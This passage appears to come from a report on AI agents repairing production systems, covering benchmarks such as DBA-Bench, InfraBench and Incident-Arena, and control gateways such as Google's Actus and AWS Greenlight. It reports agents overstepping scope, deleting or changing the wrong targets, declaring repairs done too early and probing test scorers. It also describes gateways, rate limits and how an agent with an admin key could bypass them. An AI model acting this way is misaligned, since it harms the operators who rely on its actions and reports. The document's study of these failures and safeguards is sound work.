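The researchers then injected each fault again on a live cluster and carried out Qwen's plans. All 146 plans they had classed as valid restored the service within 75 seconds. But they counted a recovery only if they had already classed the plan as valid, so the true recovery rate could be higher than the reported 48.3%. The test doesn't show how many of the other 156 plans would have restored the service, done nothing or done harm.

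Even so, the results show why a diagnosis score is a poor estimate of p, the probability of a correct repair in the rule for when to act. Suppose an agent finds the cause in 78% of incidents, the best result on Online Boutique in Wang and colleagues' tests, and then chooses a valid repair in 60.5% of those incidents. It diagnoses and repairs 47% of all incidents correctly. If a correct repair gains the shop $5,000 and a wrong one costs it $10,000, acting alone makes sense when p is above 67%. Using the diagnosis score as p, the shop would expect to gain $1,700 per incident by letting the agent act alone. With p at 47%, it would lose about $2,900 per incident if every invalid repair did the full damage.

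### Repairs on the wrong target

An agent can choose the right operation and apply it to the wrong thing. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with 69 routine tasks, such as rolling back a staging release, deleting a crashed program or silencing a known alarm. They based each task on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool.

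Every task has 32 versions, for 2,208 prompts in all. The versions differ in how clearly the prompt states the action, how precisely it identifies the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or reach shared or production systems. Everything else stays the same, including the correct action. A program compares the system before and after each run. The agent oversteps if it changes the wrong object or does more than the task requires, and it succeeds safely only if it takes the intended action and does nothing else.

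| Agent program and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% |

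The paper's best-known result is that agents overstep in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they act. Its abstract mistakenly gives this as a share of all runs, as do Fu and colleagues. The range over all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%. A company can use the higher range to estimate how many of its agent's changes will be wrong, and the lower one to estimate damage per alarm.

DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and also overstepped most often, because it acted far more often than the others. A ranking by completed tasks alone would put it first.

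Agents did the most damage when the target was unclear. When the prompt named the exact object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. When the prompt used a loose description that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", only 8.6% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes, and in 75.1% the agent changed something it shouldn't have touched. Agents acted only somewhat less often with the vaguest target (59.5% of runs) than with an exact one (70.9%).

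Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread through production (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). An engineer would normally slow down when the possible damage is greater. A company can't rely on these agents to do so, and has to build the extra caution into permissions or approval rules.

The shop's agent faces a similar problem because an alarm identifies a symptom, and the agent has to work out what to repair. If the agent reports only that "a recent release" broke checkout, the rollback could apply to the 02:40 version of checkout or to the recommendations page released at 03:00. Including the service and exact version in the diagnosis removes this ambiguity. The approver or gateway can require both before considering the repair.

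Repairs to running systems were also the riskiest tasks. Agents exceeded the permitted scope in 59.8% of runs on deployments and traffic and 77.2% of runs on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with at most 37.6% in each of the other seven task groups. Ji and colleagues attribute the higher rates to shared controls. Editing a routing rule, for example, can redirect traffic for services not named in the prompt, whereas deleting an old file affects only that file. They caution that the infrastructure group is too small for a precise estimate.

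Some agents asked a question instead of guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 38% to 45% of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in fewer than 2%. The program running the model also mattered, since Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex but 10.5% inside OpenCode. An on-call agent may ask when nobody is awake to answer, so its question has to count as an escalation.

These rates don't predict how often an agent will overstep in production. Most of the prompts are deliberately vague, the researchers switched off all confirmations, and the Kubernetes tools are imitations. The models are also small or older ones. But the agents responded weakly to possible damage in all five configurations, and the vendor of a stronger model would need to show that the model behaves differently.

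### Database repairs by agents and by people

Databases are a hard test of safe repair, because a change can restore speed and still lose data or block other users. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets up 106 scenarios on live PostgreSQL databases with active workloads. The agent can query and change the database over many steps, and can search thousands of metrics and business logs. Any repair passes if the database measurably recovers or the fault disappears, as long as the repair doesn't break the scenario's safety rules.

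Eight automated systems each attempted every scenario once, for a total of 848 runs. They diagnosed the fault in 32.7% of runs, achieved the required outcome in 19.6% and did so safely in 12.4%. At most 38% of the correct diagnoses led to a safe repair, since some safe repairs may not have followed a correct diagnosis. The systems broke a safety rule in about 61 of the 166 successful runs, more than a third. A test that checked only whether the database had recovered would have passed all 61.

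The best automated system safely repaired 19 of the 106 scenarios (17.9%), while the human database administrators repaired 99 (93.4%). This is one of the largest gaps between people and agents in this field, but the comparison may be partly unfair to the agents. The paper's abstract omits the number of administrators, their time limit, their tools and how well they knew the test system, any of which could have raised the human score.

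Time matters because a person without a deadline can try a change, watch the effect and reverse it. An engineer at the shop would do less well at 03:07 with customers waiting. Tools matter because an administrator can see a sudden rise on a graph in a second, while a language model may have to request the same numbers and read them as text. Familiarity could matter most, because someone who had helped build the scenarios, or had worked through similar ones on the same database, would recognise a fault that the agent was seeing for the first time. But that advantage is realistic for a company deciding whether to replace its on-call engineer, since its engineers do know the system.

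Such advantages probably don't explain the whole gap. If they accounted for half of the humans' safe repairs, people would still succeed in 47% of scenarios, more than two and a half times as often as the best agent. Even if the comparison with agents was unfair, the human result shows that nearly all the scenarios have a safe solution, so impossible safety rules don't explain the agents' failures.

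Difficulty widened the gap further. The automated systems' safe repairs fell from 19.6% of the scenarios rated easy to 7.6% of the hard ones.

Two of the eight systems were specialised database agents that ran on GPT-5.5, and stronger models have appeared since. *DiagDBench* (2026), a benchmark published in November, tests eight agents, including one that uses GPT-6 Astra. Each agent receives administrator credentials and a description of the problem, and must submit a diagnosis and the code for a repair. Their scores on PostgreSQL ranged from 20 to 57. The benchmark uses its own scoring procedure, so these scores can't be compared with DBA-Bench's rate of safe repairs and don't show whether the newer model has closed any of the gap.

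### Root access and unfinished repairs

Agents do much better when a test mainly checks whether the system works again. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 infrastructure tasks and root access, which allows every operation on a machine. The tasks include recovering a crashed machine, repairing a disk array and correcting a database connection pool's settings. It tested 18 combinations of agent program and model, with three attempts per task and usually 30 minutes per attempt.

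The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and only 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up. All 18 combinations left something behind, so an engineer would still have to finish the work. Not every task tests all three, so the percentages don't follow the same repairs through successive stages. The instructions described the operation but didn't reveal the checks, and some agents may have stopped once they had done what the prompt asked.

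At the shop, a leftover might be an incident record that stays open, which is a nuisance, or a copy of the checkout database that the agent made as a precaution and never deleted. The copy contains customers' data and may have weaker access rules than the original.

Gao and colleagues also had a language model review the recorded commands for seven types of danger, including destructive shortcuts and efforts to probe the program that scored the test. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, or 0.16%. The rate per attempt was higher because each attempt involved many commands. The study scheduled 648 attempts, or about 24 for every flagged command. If the shop's agent handled one incident a day at that rate, it would issue a risky command about every three and a half weeks.

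The reviewer could have missed dangerous commands or flagged harmless ones. It also checked commands only after they had run, so it didn't block any. The count therefore indicates how often agents with full permissions take risky actions, not how much damage those actions would do in production.

Spending more didn't reliably improve results. The estimated cost of running the tests varied more than a hundredfold between combinations, but the most expensive ones weren't the most reliable. The best combination completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly.

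### What each benchmark accepts as success

Much of the difference between these scores comes from different definitions of success. AIOpsLab and the original ITBench, both from 2025, were early benchmarks for testing repairs on live systems. According to Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab counts a repair as successful if every service is up afterwards, while ITBench counts it as successful if the alarm clears.

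*SREGym* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the fault to be gone and the system to be healthy again. It contains 90 problems on live systems, with background noise that an agent could mistake for the fault. Some problems involve metastable failures, and others involve several connected faults. Frontier agents' end-to-end results differed by up to 40% depending on the kind of failure, so a company that sees mostly overloads and connected faults could get a very different result from the average.

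The shop's four repairs show how much the definition can matter. The table assumes that a test checks the shop at 03:15, that "up" means the programs are running, and that the 02:40 release stored orders in a format the old version can't read.

| What counts as success | Benchmark | Repairs that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every service is up | AIOpsLab | All four | 100% |
| The alarm has cleared | Original ITBench | Restart, higher limit, rollback | 75% |
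| The service has recovered and no data is lost | Similar to DBA-Bench | Restart, higher limit | 50% |
| The fault is gone and the system is healthy | SREGym | Rollback | 25% |
| The fault is gone and no data is lost | None of these four | None | 0% |

The same agent, taking the same four actions, could score anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on how a safe repair is defined. The restart ranks higher if the test is whether data was lost, and the rollback ranks higher if the test is whether the fault was removed. Under the strictest definition, no single action passes. The right response is then to restart, call a developer and wait for a patch, which a benchmark that requires one complete repair would count as a failure.

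Weak definitions of a successful repair also let agents pass by taking shortcuts. An agent could clear the shop's alarm by raising its threshold from 1% to 100%, but customers still couldn't pay. If a test only checks that the fault is gone, an agent could pass by deleting the checkout service, so SREGym also requires the system to be healthy.

According to Fu and colleagues' comparison, DBA-Bench checks whether a repair damaged something else or went beyond its proper scope, InfraBench checks this in part, and AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym don't. The repair scores of AOI and STRATUS come from AIOpsLab, so they are weak evidence of how safe those repairs were. Except for some AIOpsLab tasks, these repair tests don't include healthy systems as controls, so they also don't measure how often an agent tries to repair a system that has no fault.

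The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) sensibly proposes that an agent should receive more authority only after an evaluation at that new level has shown both recovery and acceptable side effects. A diagnosis score alone therefore can't justify letting an agent roll back a release.

For the shop's connection leak, a test should pass a repair only if customers can pay, every order is still readable, nothing outside the checkout service has changed, and the connection count stays near 200 for longer than the 27 minutes a restart would keep it there. The test should also accept an escalation, counted separately from a repair, when the release record shows that a rollback would make orders unreadable. Otherwise an agent that guesses will score at least as well as one that asks for help.

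## Checking an action before it runs

Agents often choose a bad repair after a correct diagnosis, so something other than the agent has to check each proposal before it reaches production. Google and AWS use a separate program with fixed rules for this, and many companies also require a person's approval. The program applies its rules every time, but it can't evaluate anything the rules don't cover. A person can, but people also approve bad repairs, and customers have to wait for the approver, who may be asleep.

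### Why the agent shouldn't carry out its own proposal

If a separate program checks each change an agent proposes, a bad choice can cause damage only if the checker's rules also fail to prohibit it. InfoQ (2026) describes this division in AWS's agent products, where the model proposes a tool call and only a policy engine can accept or reject it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a language model can propose a harmful action with complete confidence and doesn't reliably distinguish commands from data. AWS therefore advises treating the model as an untrusted actor.

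An easier measure is to put an instruction in the prompt, such as "never delete storage". That instruction is only one influence on the model's output, alongside everything else in its input, including log lines and old runbooks. It makes bad proposals rarer but doesn't block the ones that remain. Suppose the shop's agent follows it in 199 of every 200 cases where a deletion looks attractive, and two such cases come up each week. The agent would then delete something about once every two years, which is too often for data with no other copy. Microsoft's agent made this kind of error when it went ahead after running three of the five safety checks in its instructions.

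Shawn Bice of AWS explains the difference with chess, where the rules of the game, rather than a prompt, determine which moves are possible, according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*.

The separation works only if the agent has no other route to production. The rules in HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, for example, apply to traffic that passes through AWS's gateway. If the shop's agent can also open a command line with an administrator's key, it can send the dangerous request without going through the gateway.

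### Google's gateway, check by check

Google's action gateway, Actus, applies the same checks to agents and humans, so it can also catch an engineer's typing error. Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that the tools behind the gateway must not be able to take down production on their own, whoever calls them.

Actus gives the agent a registry of permitted tools, such as draining traffic or adding capacity. Google's engineers curate the registry, and Actus filters it to suit the situation. The shop's registry might include tools to roll back, restart one replica, change the total number of replicas and turn each feature flag on or off. An agent can't request a storage deletion if the registry has no tool for it. But with a short list, an agent may pick the closest available tool when the right one is missing, so the list should always include escalation.

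The agent submits its choice, and Actus fills in the missing parameters to produce a concrete plan. For example, "Roll back checkout" might become "change the production checkout deployment from version 8.14 to 8.13, four replicas at a time". The later checks apply to this plan, not to the agent's wording. Because a gateway can fill in the wrong values, it should refuse any request that doesn't identify one service and one version.

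The next check is a dry run, which simulates the action and reports what it would change without changing anything. Google requires every system that agents use to support dry runs, so that the agent, the gateway and any human reviewer can predict the action's outcome and blast radius. How much a dry run reveals depends on the system. In Kubernetes, it shows whether the cluster would accept the request and what the deployment record would look like afterwards, but it doesn't start any programs.

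A dry run of the shop's rollback would succeed, but the rollback itself could stall. Some deployments start new replicas and wait until they are ready before stopping old ones. At 03:10 the database has no free connections, so the new replicas would never become ready. The gateway needs a separate rule that old replicas must stop first, which frees about 12 connections for each one.

Actus also checks that the action targets an open incident. When the service is healthy, this stops an agent from acting on an old chat message or on text an attacker planted. The incident should concern the same service as the action. Otherwise, an alarm on checkout could justify a change to payroll.

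The check for concurrent actions looks for other changes in progress. Suppose the shop runs at three sites, each able to handle 500 requests a second, and customers are sending 700 a second in total. Draining one site is safe because the other two can handle 1,000. But if two agents each ask to drain a different site, and the gateway checks both requests before either drain begins, both pass, and the one remaining site is overloaded. The gateway has to reserve the spare capacity when it accepts a drain request, or process drain requests one at a time.

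The capacity check is simple arithmetic on current measurements, and Google's gateway combines it with global rate limits. A rate limit is most useful when an agent would otherwise make the same mistake in all 200 services it manages. If the limit is three rollbacks in ten minutes, the agent can wrongly roll back only three services in that time, which gives someone a chance to notice.

A limit can also be too high to have any effect. An agent that kept restarting the leaking checkout service would do so about every 27 minutes, so a limit of three restarts an hour would never stop it, but a limit of two restarts per incident would. Google also requires circuit breakers, which automatically cut off an agent that gets stuck in a loop.

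An action that passes these checks can still be unwise at that moment, so Google scores its risk. The score is based on deployments in progress, other active incidents, the time of day and the error budget, which is the amount of failure a team tolerates in a given period. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't publish the formula or the threshold. Anyone who designs such a score should keep absolute conditions out of it, because in a weighted sum, a quiet hour and an ample error budget could outweigh the fact that a rollback would make orders unreadable. Dai and colleagues avoided this by setting separate limits on blast radius, reversibility and uncertainty.

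If an agent asks to act alone and the score is too high, or production looks abnormal, Actus downgrades the request from L3 to L2, which means it holds the action and asks a human engineer to approve it. This is better than refusing the request because the agent's work isn't wasted, but many downgrades at once can overwhelm the people on call. During a regional outage everything looks abnormal, so 30 requests might arrive together. If one engineer spends four minutes on each, the last service waits two hours. A company needs to decide beforehand which requests engineers will review first.

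The gateway also has to keep working during the outages it is meant to handle. If it had stored its records in the shop's checkout database, it would have stopped at 03:07 too. Google doesn't report how many requests Actus refuses or downgrades, or how many of those refusals were mistakes.

### Rules and proofs in AWS Greenlight

AWS Greenlight, available in preview since the start of December 2026, helps companies write the rules for such a gateway and uses logic to check them. By default, it denies an agent access to every tool and network destination, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). The customer decides which connections to allow. A language model drafts detailed rules from material the customer picks, such as runbooks, security standards and records of past tool calls. People approve the rules, and Greenlight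 deploys them where the agent can't change them, either in AWS's gateway for agents or in Strands Box, an isolated environment in which an agent can run.

Before changing the rules, a team can check which recorded calls the new rules would have blocked. The shop could replay three months of repairs that engineers judged correct. If a new rule blocks 6 of 40 repairs, it is probably too strict. The replay doesn't cover harmful calls that no agent has tried yet, so AWS adds automated reasoning.

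Automated reasoning treats the rules as logical formulas. Suppose the shop wants to know that no permitted request can delete storage. For any request r, the tool asks whether both of these statements can be true:

allowed(r) and deletes_storage(r).

If it finds such a request, it returns the request as a counterexample, and the shop can close the gap. If the formulas rule out every such request, it has proved that none exists. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Greenlight also looks for combinations of access that allow an unintended action. For example, an agent at the shop might lack permission to delete storage but be allowed to run any maintenance job, including one that deletes old volumes.

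The proof is strong because it covers every request that the model can describe. Some accounts of the launch make it sound like a very good test. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes to AWS the claim that if a policy holds in one scenario, it can be trusted in any situation, but holding in one scenario does not prove that.

The tool may also fail to reach a verdict. According to an AWS post on automated reasoning, a sound system may be unable to determine something, but it backs any verdict it does reach with a proof that people can inspect. A gateway should block any action the tool can't reach a verdict on.

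AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued for Greenlight with a calculation reported in ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. He said that an agent that errs in 0.1% of steps has about a 35% chance (more precisely, 36.8%) of getting through 1,000 steps correctly. The calculation assumes that one error ruins the task. An incident investigation might take only 30 steps, which gives a 97% chance of no error, and most of those steps only read data, so a mistake would usually just waste time. Greenlight also doesn't raise the success rate to 100%, because it stops only the errors that break a rule.

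### Two proposals at the shop

The rules below are for the checkout service. They use the notation of Cedar, the language of AWS's policy engine for agents. Greenlight's own format may differ.

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"repair",
  action == Action::"rollback",
  resource == Service::"checkout"
)
when {
  context.incidentOpen &&
  context.minutesSinceRelease <= 60 &&
  context.countFlatBeforeRelease &&
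  context.countClimbingSince &&
  context.target == context.previousVersion &&
  context.safeToRollBack &&
  context.otherChanges == 0 &&
  context.maxReplicasOut <= 4 &&
  context.oldReplicasStopFirst
};

forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"deleteStorage",
  resource
);
```

The first block permits one identity to perform one action on one service if all nine conditions hold. The second forbids all agents from deleting any storage. Cedar denies any action that no rule permits.

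The source of the values a rule checks matters as much as the rule. The example in Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* permits a refund if the amount in the request is below 200. This is safe because the refund tool will pay exactly that amount. But whether a rollback would make orders unreadable depends on the release, so the shop's gateway has to look up "safeToRollBack" rather than take it from the request, as it does with the diagnosing agent's evidence.

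At 03:10 the agent proposes rolling checkout back from version 8.14 to 8.13. Suppose that version 8.14 changed neither the schema nor the order format, and that customers are sending 150 requests a second.

| Condition | What the gateway finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An incident is open on checkout | The error-rate alarm of 03:07 | Pass |
| The release is at most an hour old | Version 8.14 went out at 02:40 | Pass |
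| The connection count was flat before the release | About 200 all evening | Pass |
| The count has climbed since | A straight line from 200 to 500 | Pass |
| The target is the previous version | 8.13 ran until 02:40 | Pass |
| The release record allows a rollback | No change to schema or order format | Pass |
| No other change is in progress | None on checkout or its database | Pass |
| At most four replicas are out at once | The other 36 can handle 900 requests a second | Pass |
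| Old replicas stop before new ones start | The plan specifies this order | Pass |

The gateway starts the rollback. If the agent had blamed the recommendations page released at 03:00, its request would have failed because this rule covers only checkout. A broader rule for all services would also have blocked the request, because the connection count was already rising before that release.

Suppose instead that the agent misreads the refused connections as a sign of a full disk. It finds a storage volume called "orders-archive" that no program has read for 60 days and proposes deleting it. No rule permits this, so the gateway refuses. The "forbid" rule also blocks the deletion, and would still block it if someone later gave the agent broad permission to manage storage, because in Cedar a prohibition overrides any permission.

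The prohibition has no conditions because Cedar ignores a rule that it can't evaluate, for instance when a value is missing. Ignoring a "permit" rule is safe because the gateway then refuses the request, but an ignored "forbid" rule no longer blocks the request it was written to stop.

After a refusal, an agent may try another way to reach the same goal, such as setting the volume to expire after one day. The gateway refuses that request by default too. Several refusals in one incident suggest that the agent has misunderstood the problem, so the gateway should pass the incident to a person.

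Cedar checks each request separately, so requests that each pass can still cause harm together. Suppose the shop adds a rule that lets the agent restart up to four replicas per request. At the evening peak, four requests within a minute, each for four replicas, would all pass and restart 16 replicas in total, enough to start the self-sustaining overload described earlier. InfoQ reports that AWS has extended Cedar with a language called Dogwood, whose rules can depend on earlier events, for instance by requiring prior approval or limiting a running total. A limit of 11 replicas restarting at a time would allow the first two requests and refuse the third.

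### What the proof leaves out

Like the earlier proofs about overload, Greenlight's proofs hold only for the system as modelled, as Bice concedes. Computertrends adds that they don't show whether the customer chose the right rules. In the shop's model, a rollback only changes the version. If version 8.13 starts by running a clean-up job that deletes a table 8.14 still needs, the rollback can destroy data even though the proof is correct.

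Rules drafted from documents and past behaviour can also repeat old mistakes. If agents restarted checkout every week last year because of an unfixed leak, the records make frequent restarts look normal, and a model may draft a rule that permits them. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS acknowledges the general problem for a related product, whose quality of results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy. Someone who knows the service therefore has to read the draft rules.

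A repair based on a wrong diagnosis can also pass the check. If a marketing program began opening database connections at 02:40, just as the release went out, all nine conditions would hold, but rolling back the release wouldn't help.

There is little evidence yet on how well Greenlight performs. Help Net Security describes how early customers, including Delta Air Lines and the mortgage audit technology company LoanLogics, plan to use it. Before relying on it, a company would want to know how many harmful calls it has stopped in practice and how many good ones it has blocked.

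### What an approver has to see

A person can notice that the marketing program is the real cause, but only with the right information. For the shop's rollback, the approval message should include the service's name, both versions, the dry run's output, and the graph of the connection count around 02:40. It should also give a specific reason the request needs a human, such as "the release record is missing" rather than "high risk", so that the engineer knows the one question left to answer.

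The message should also include evidence against the proposal, such as another program that started at the same time. An agent's summary tends to support the agent's conclusion, so the gateway should supply the facts it looked up itself. The engineer also needs to know how to undo the change and how much harm each minute of waiting does. At Google, engineers can comment on each step of AI Operator's investigation or redirect it, so they can do more than approve or reject a proposal.

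Approval can go out of date. Suppose the gateway checks the rollback at 03:10, a developer releases version 8.15 with a fix at 03:18, and the engineer approves the rollback at 03:25. The rollback would remove the fix. The gateway therefore has to run all its checks again after the approval, immediately before the change.

### Approval by habit

People who approve an agent's actions miss some of the bad ones, and they probably miss a larger share as the agent improves. If 98 of 100 proposals are right and a proper check takes five minutes, an engineer has to spend more than four hours checking, on average, to catch one mistake. An engineer who approves everything without checking is still right 98% of the time and finishes sooner, which is even more tempting when the engineer is tired and customers are waiting.

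Direct measurements of this effect among on-call engineers are scarce. In the conference slides *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko says that keeping a human in the loop "doesn't work" because people rubber-stamp AI suggestions, but gives no data. Budichenko also recommends that people verify high-risk actions and final decisions, which relies on the same kind of human check. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn of fatigue and rubber-stamping too, but among engineers who review large amounts of AI-written code, and they also give no measurements.

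Better evidence comes from other fields. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite conflicting evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task. The study suggests that on-call engineers would err in the same direction, but a flight simulator differs too much from an on-call shift for the shop to rely on the study's error rates.

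The shop can measure its own rate by including wrong proposals in drills and counting how many the engineers approve. It would need many wrong proposals, because if engineers approve 5 of 20, the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. Engineers are also more alert in a daytime drill than they would be at 03:07, so the measured rate will probably be too low.

### What approval costs at 3 a.m.

The usual objection to these safeguards is that waiting for approval also does harm. Google gives its alarm-enrichment system only about two minutes because any delay in mitigation is harmful. Wheatley reports that many users think human review defeats the purpose of automation because agents are constantly waiting for people.

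The earlier rule for when to act can include this cost. As before, p is the probability that the repair is right, G the gain from not waiting and H the harm from a wrong repair. Let c be the share of wrong repairs that the approver catches. If the approver never rejects a good repair, letting the agent act alone is better on average when

p > cH / (G + cH).

Suppose the shop's G of $5,000 comes from the 20 minutes an engineer takes to wake up and log in, at $250 a minute. With H at $50,000, the earlier threshold of 91% applies only if the approver catches every mistake. The threshold drops to 88% if the approver catches three mistakes in four, and to 71% if the approver catches only one in four. It drops because the approval prevents less harm, even though the agent is no safer.

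By the same formula, approval is more worthwhile when an engineer is already at a desk. If the engineer answers within two minutes, G is only $500 at the same rate of sales. With an approver who catches three mistakes in four, the agent would have to be right 98.7% of the time to justify acting alone. A company could reasonably require approval for a repair during office hours and let the agent make the same repair alone at night. For a repair that might destroy $2 million of data, the night-time threshold is still 99.7%, so an engineer has to approve it even then.

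Bice proposes moving people from "in the loop", where they approve each action, to "on the loop", where they supervise an agent whose main limits have been verified beforehand. His example is an airline that makes 100,000 booking changes a day, where a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 passengers. If each approval took a minute, the airline would need more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts to approve them all. An on-call team with one incident a day has few enough actions to approve by hand, so its reason to avoid approvals is the delay they add.

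Approving rules has an advantage for that team too, because engineers can review them in the daytime, with colleagues and without an outage. But a mistake in a rule affects every incident the rule covers, not just one, so the nine conditions for the checkout rollback deserve much more scrutiny than any single repair.

### Skills that fade

An approver needs some experience of making repairs to judge one. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation erodes that experience. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which are the hardest. They also expect the operator to take over when the automation fails, which takes more skill than usual, although the operator's skills have deteriorated from lack of use. Bainbridge added that people can't watch effectively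 for rare events for long, and that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, which their successors wouldn't have done.

If five engineers share ten incidents a month, each handles two. If an agent takes over eight of the ten, each engineer handles about one every ten weeks, and only incidents the agent couldn't solve. Budichenko claims in slides, again without data, that skills have already declined, because junior engineers never learned to work manually and senior ones have lost the ability.

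Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google take the opposite view, calling it counterproductive to artificially preserve manual skills that can't scale. They want engineers to stop responding to incidents directly and instead design guardrails, select the verified examples used to test agents, and govern how agents behave. They argue that manual incident response can't keep up when organisations are aiming for four times as many code changes.

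This is convincing for routine actions, since nobody needs to remember the exact command that drains a site if a gateway performs the drain more safely, but less so for diagnosis. Google's own system escalates to a human when it can't find the cause, and Actus requires approval when production looks abnormal. Both designs depend on someone still being able to work out what is wrong when the agent can't. Writing good guardrails takes similar knowledge, since an engineer who has never seen a rollback stall for lack of connections is unlikely to add the condition that prevents it.

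Engineers can keep that ability without doing all the routine work. Bainbridge suggested regular practice, including on simulators. Each of the shop's engineers could diagnose one recorded incident a month without seeing the agent's answer, then compare their diagnosis with the agent's. An hour a month from each of five engineers is well spent if it helps one of them reject a wrong repair that would have cost $50,000.

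## Confirming that a repair holds, undoing it and stopping

When an alarm stops after a repair, one measured value is back in its allowed range, but the system may still be broken. The Incident-Arena benchmark keeps testing a system after the agent declares it fixed. The best agent passed about 60% of attempts. Across all models, agents that had applied every step of the correct repair passed only 59% of the time, because some stopped before the system had recovered and others broke what they had just fixed. An agent that can undo failed repairs can safely try more repairs, but it can't unsend an email or restore deleted data that has no copy.

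### What a quiet alarm can miss

If the agent restarts the shop's checkout replicas at 03:10, the alarm stays off until about 03:37, although the leak continues. An agent that checked only the alarm would have to wait at least 27 minutes to notice that the restart hadn't fixed the leak. Google's AI Operator waits a set time, then stops if the alarm has cleared, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say how long it waits.

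A backlog can outlast the alarm even after a good repair. Suppose checkout also reads stock updates from a queue, and about 20 arrive each second. During the three-minute outage, 3,600 updates pile up. Checkout can then process 25 a second while 20 more arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 5 a second and takes 12 minutes to clear. Until 03:22, the shop may sell goods it no longer has, even though the error rate is normal.

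Damaged records last even longer. If the database refused a connection just after the payment provider had charged a customer's card, the customer has paid for an order that doesn't exist. A rollback doesn't create the order, so someone has to compare the provider's list of payments with the shop's list of orders.

A repair can also disappear later. If an agent raises the connection limit on a running MySQL server without changing the saved configuration, the next restart brings back the old limit. Similarly, if the release system still lists version 8.14 as current after the shop's rollback, the next routine deployment can put the leak back into production.

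### How Incident-Arena checks a repair

Fu and colleagues built Incident-Arena around these problems. Its 20 tasks run on live Kubernetes clusters with three applications: a workplace chat service modelled on Slack (13 tasks), the business software ERPNext (6) and the online shop software Saleor (1). Typical faults are a connection pool that is too small, a maintenance job that runs at a bad time and a missing database permission. The agent can read metrics and logs, has narrow permission to make repairs, and gets one hour.

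Once the agent declares the repair finished, or runs out of time, a program applies two gates, and the repair must pass both. The outcome gate sends fresh traffic for 180 seconds and measures errors, delays and the share of requests that succeed. These must stay within limits that the researchers measured on the healthy system. The safety gate restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then checks that the repair is still in place. It also checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed. For every task, the researchers confirmed that a scripted correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

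They tested ten configurations of model and agent program at every available level of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task per level, for a total of 3,000 trials. The table averages each configuration's results over its effort levels. The third column estimates how often a configuration would pass the same task three times in a row. The last column assigns each failure to a single class.

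| Model | Passed | Three passes in a row | Most common class of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 41% | Never declared the repair finished (32%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | Declared success too early (32%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 24% | Declared success too early (34%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 17% | Never declared the repair finished (27%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 18% | Repair didn't last (30%) |
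| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 15% | Off-limits change (29%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | 10% | Repair didn't last (32%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% | 9% | Off-limits change (30%) |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | 10% | Repair didn't last (33%) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% | 9% | Never declared the repair finished (36%) |

The paper gives three different best scores. Its abstract reports 64.3% for the best configuration, its conclusion reports 65% for GPT-6 Astra at the second-highest level of effort, and its task-by-task results show 36 passes in 60 trials for that setting, or 60.0%. Since 36 is 64.3% of 56, the abstract may leave out four trials. The paper also reports 1,948 failures in 3,000 trials, which implies 1,052 passes, but its table of gate verdicts contains 1,139, so differences of a few points in this benchmark mean little.

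The two gates give very different impressions of the same agents. By the paper's table of verdicts, 71% of trials passed the outcome gate and only 38% passed both. Nearly half of the systems that looked healthy under traffic therefore had a repair that wouldn't last, went too far or left damage behind. (The exact split is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere counts more failures on outcome alone than this table contains.)

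### How the repairs failed

The next table covers 1,948 failed trials. A trial can appear in several rows.

| What went wrong | Failed trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The fault, or the damage it had done, was still there | 809 | 42% |
| The repair didn't survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 | 40% |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 756 | 39% |
| The agent changed something off limits | 448 | 23% |
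| The agent never declared the repair finished | 317 | 16% |

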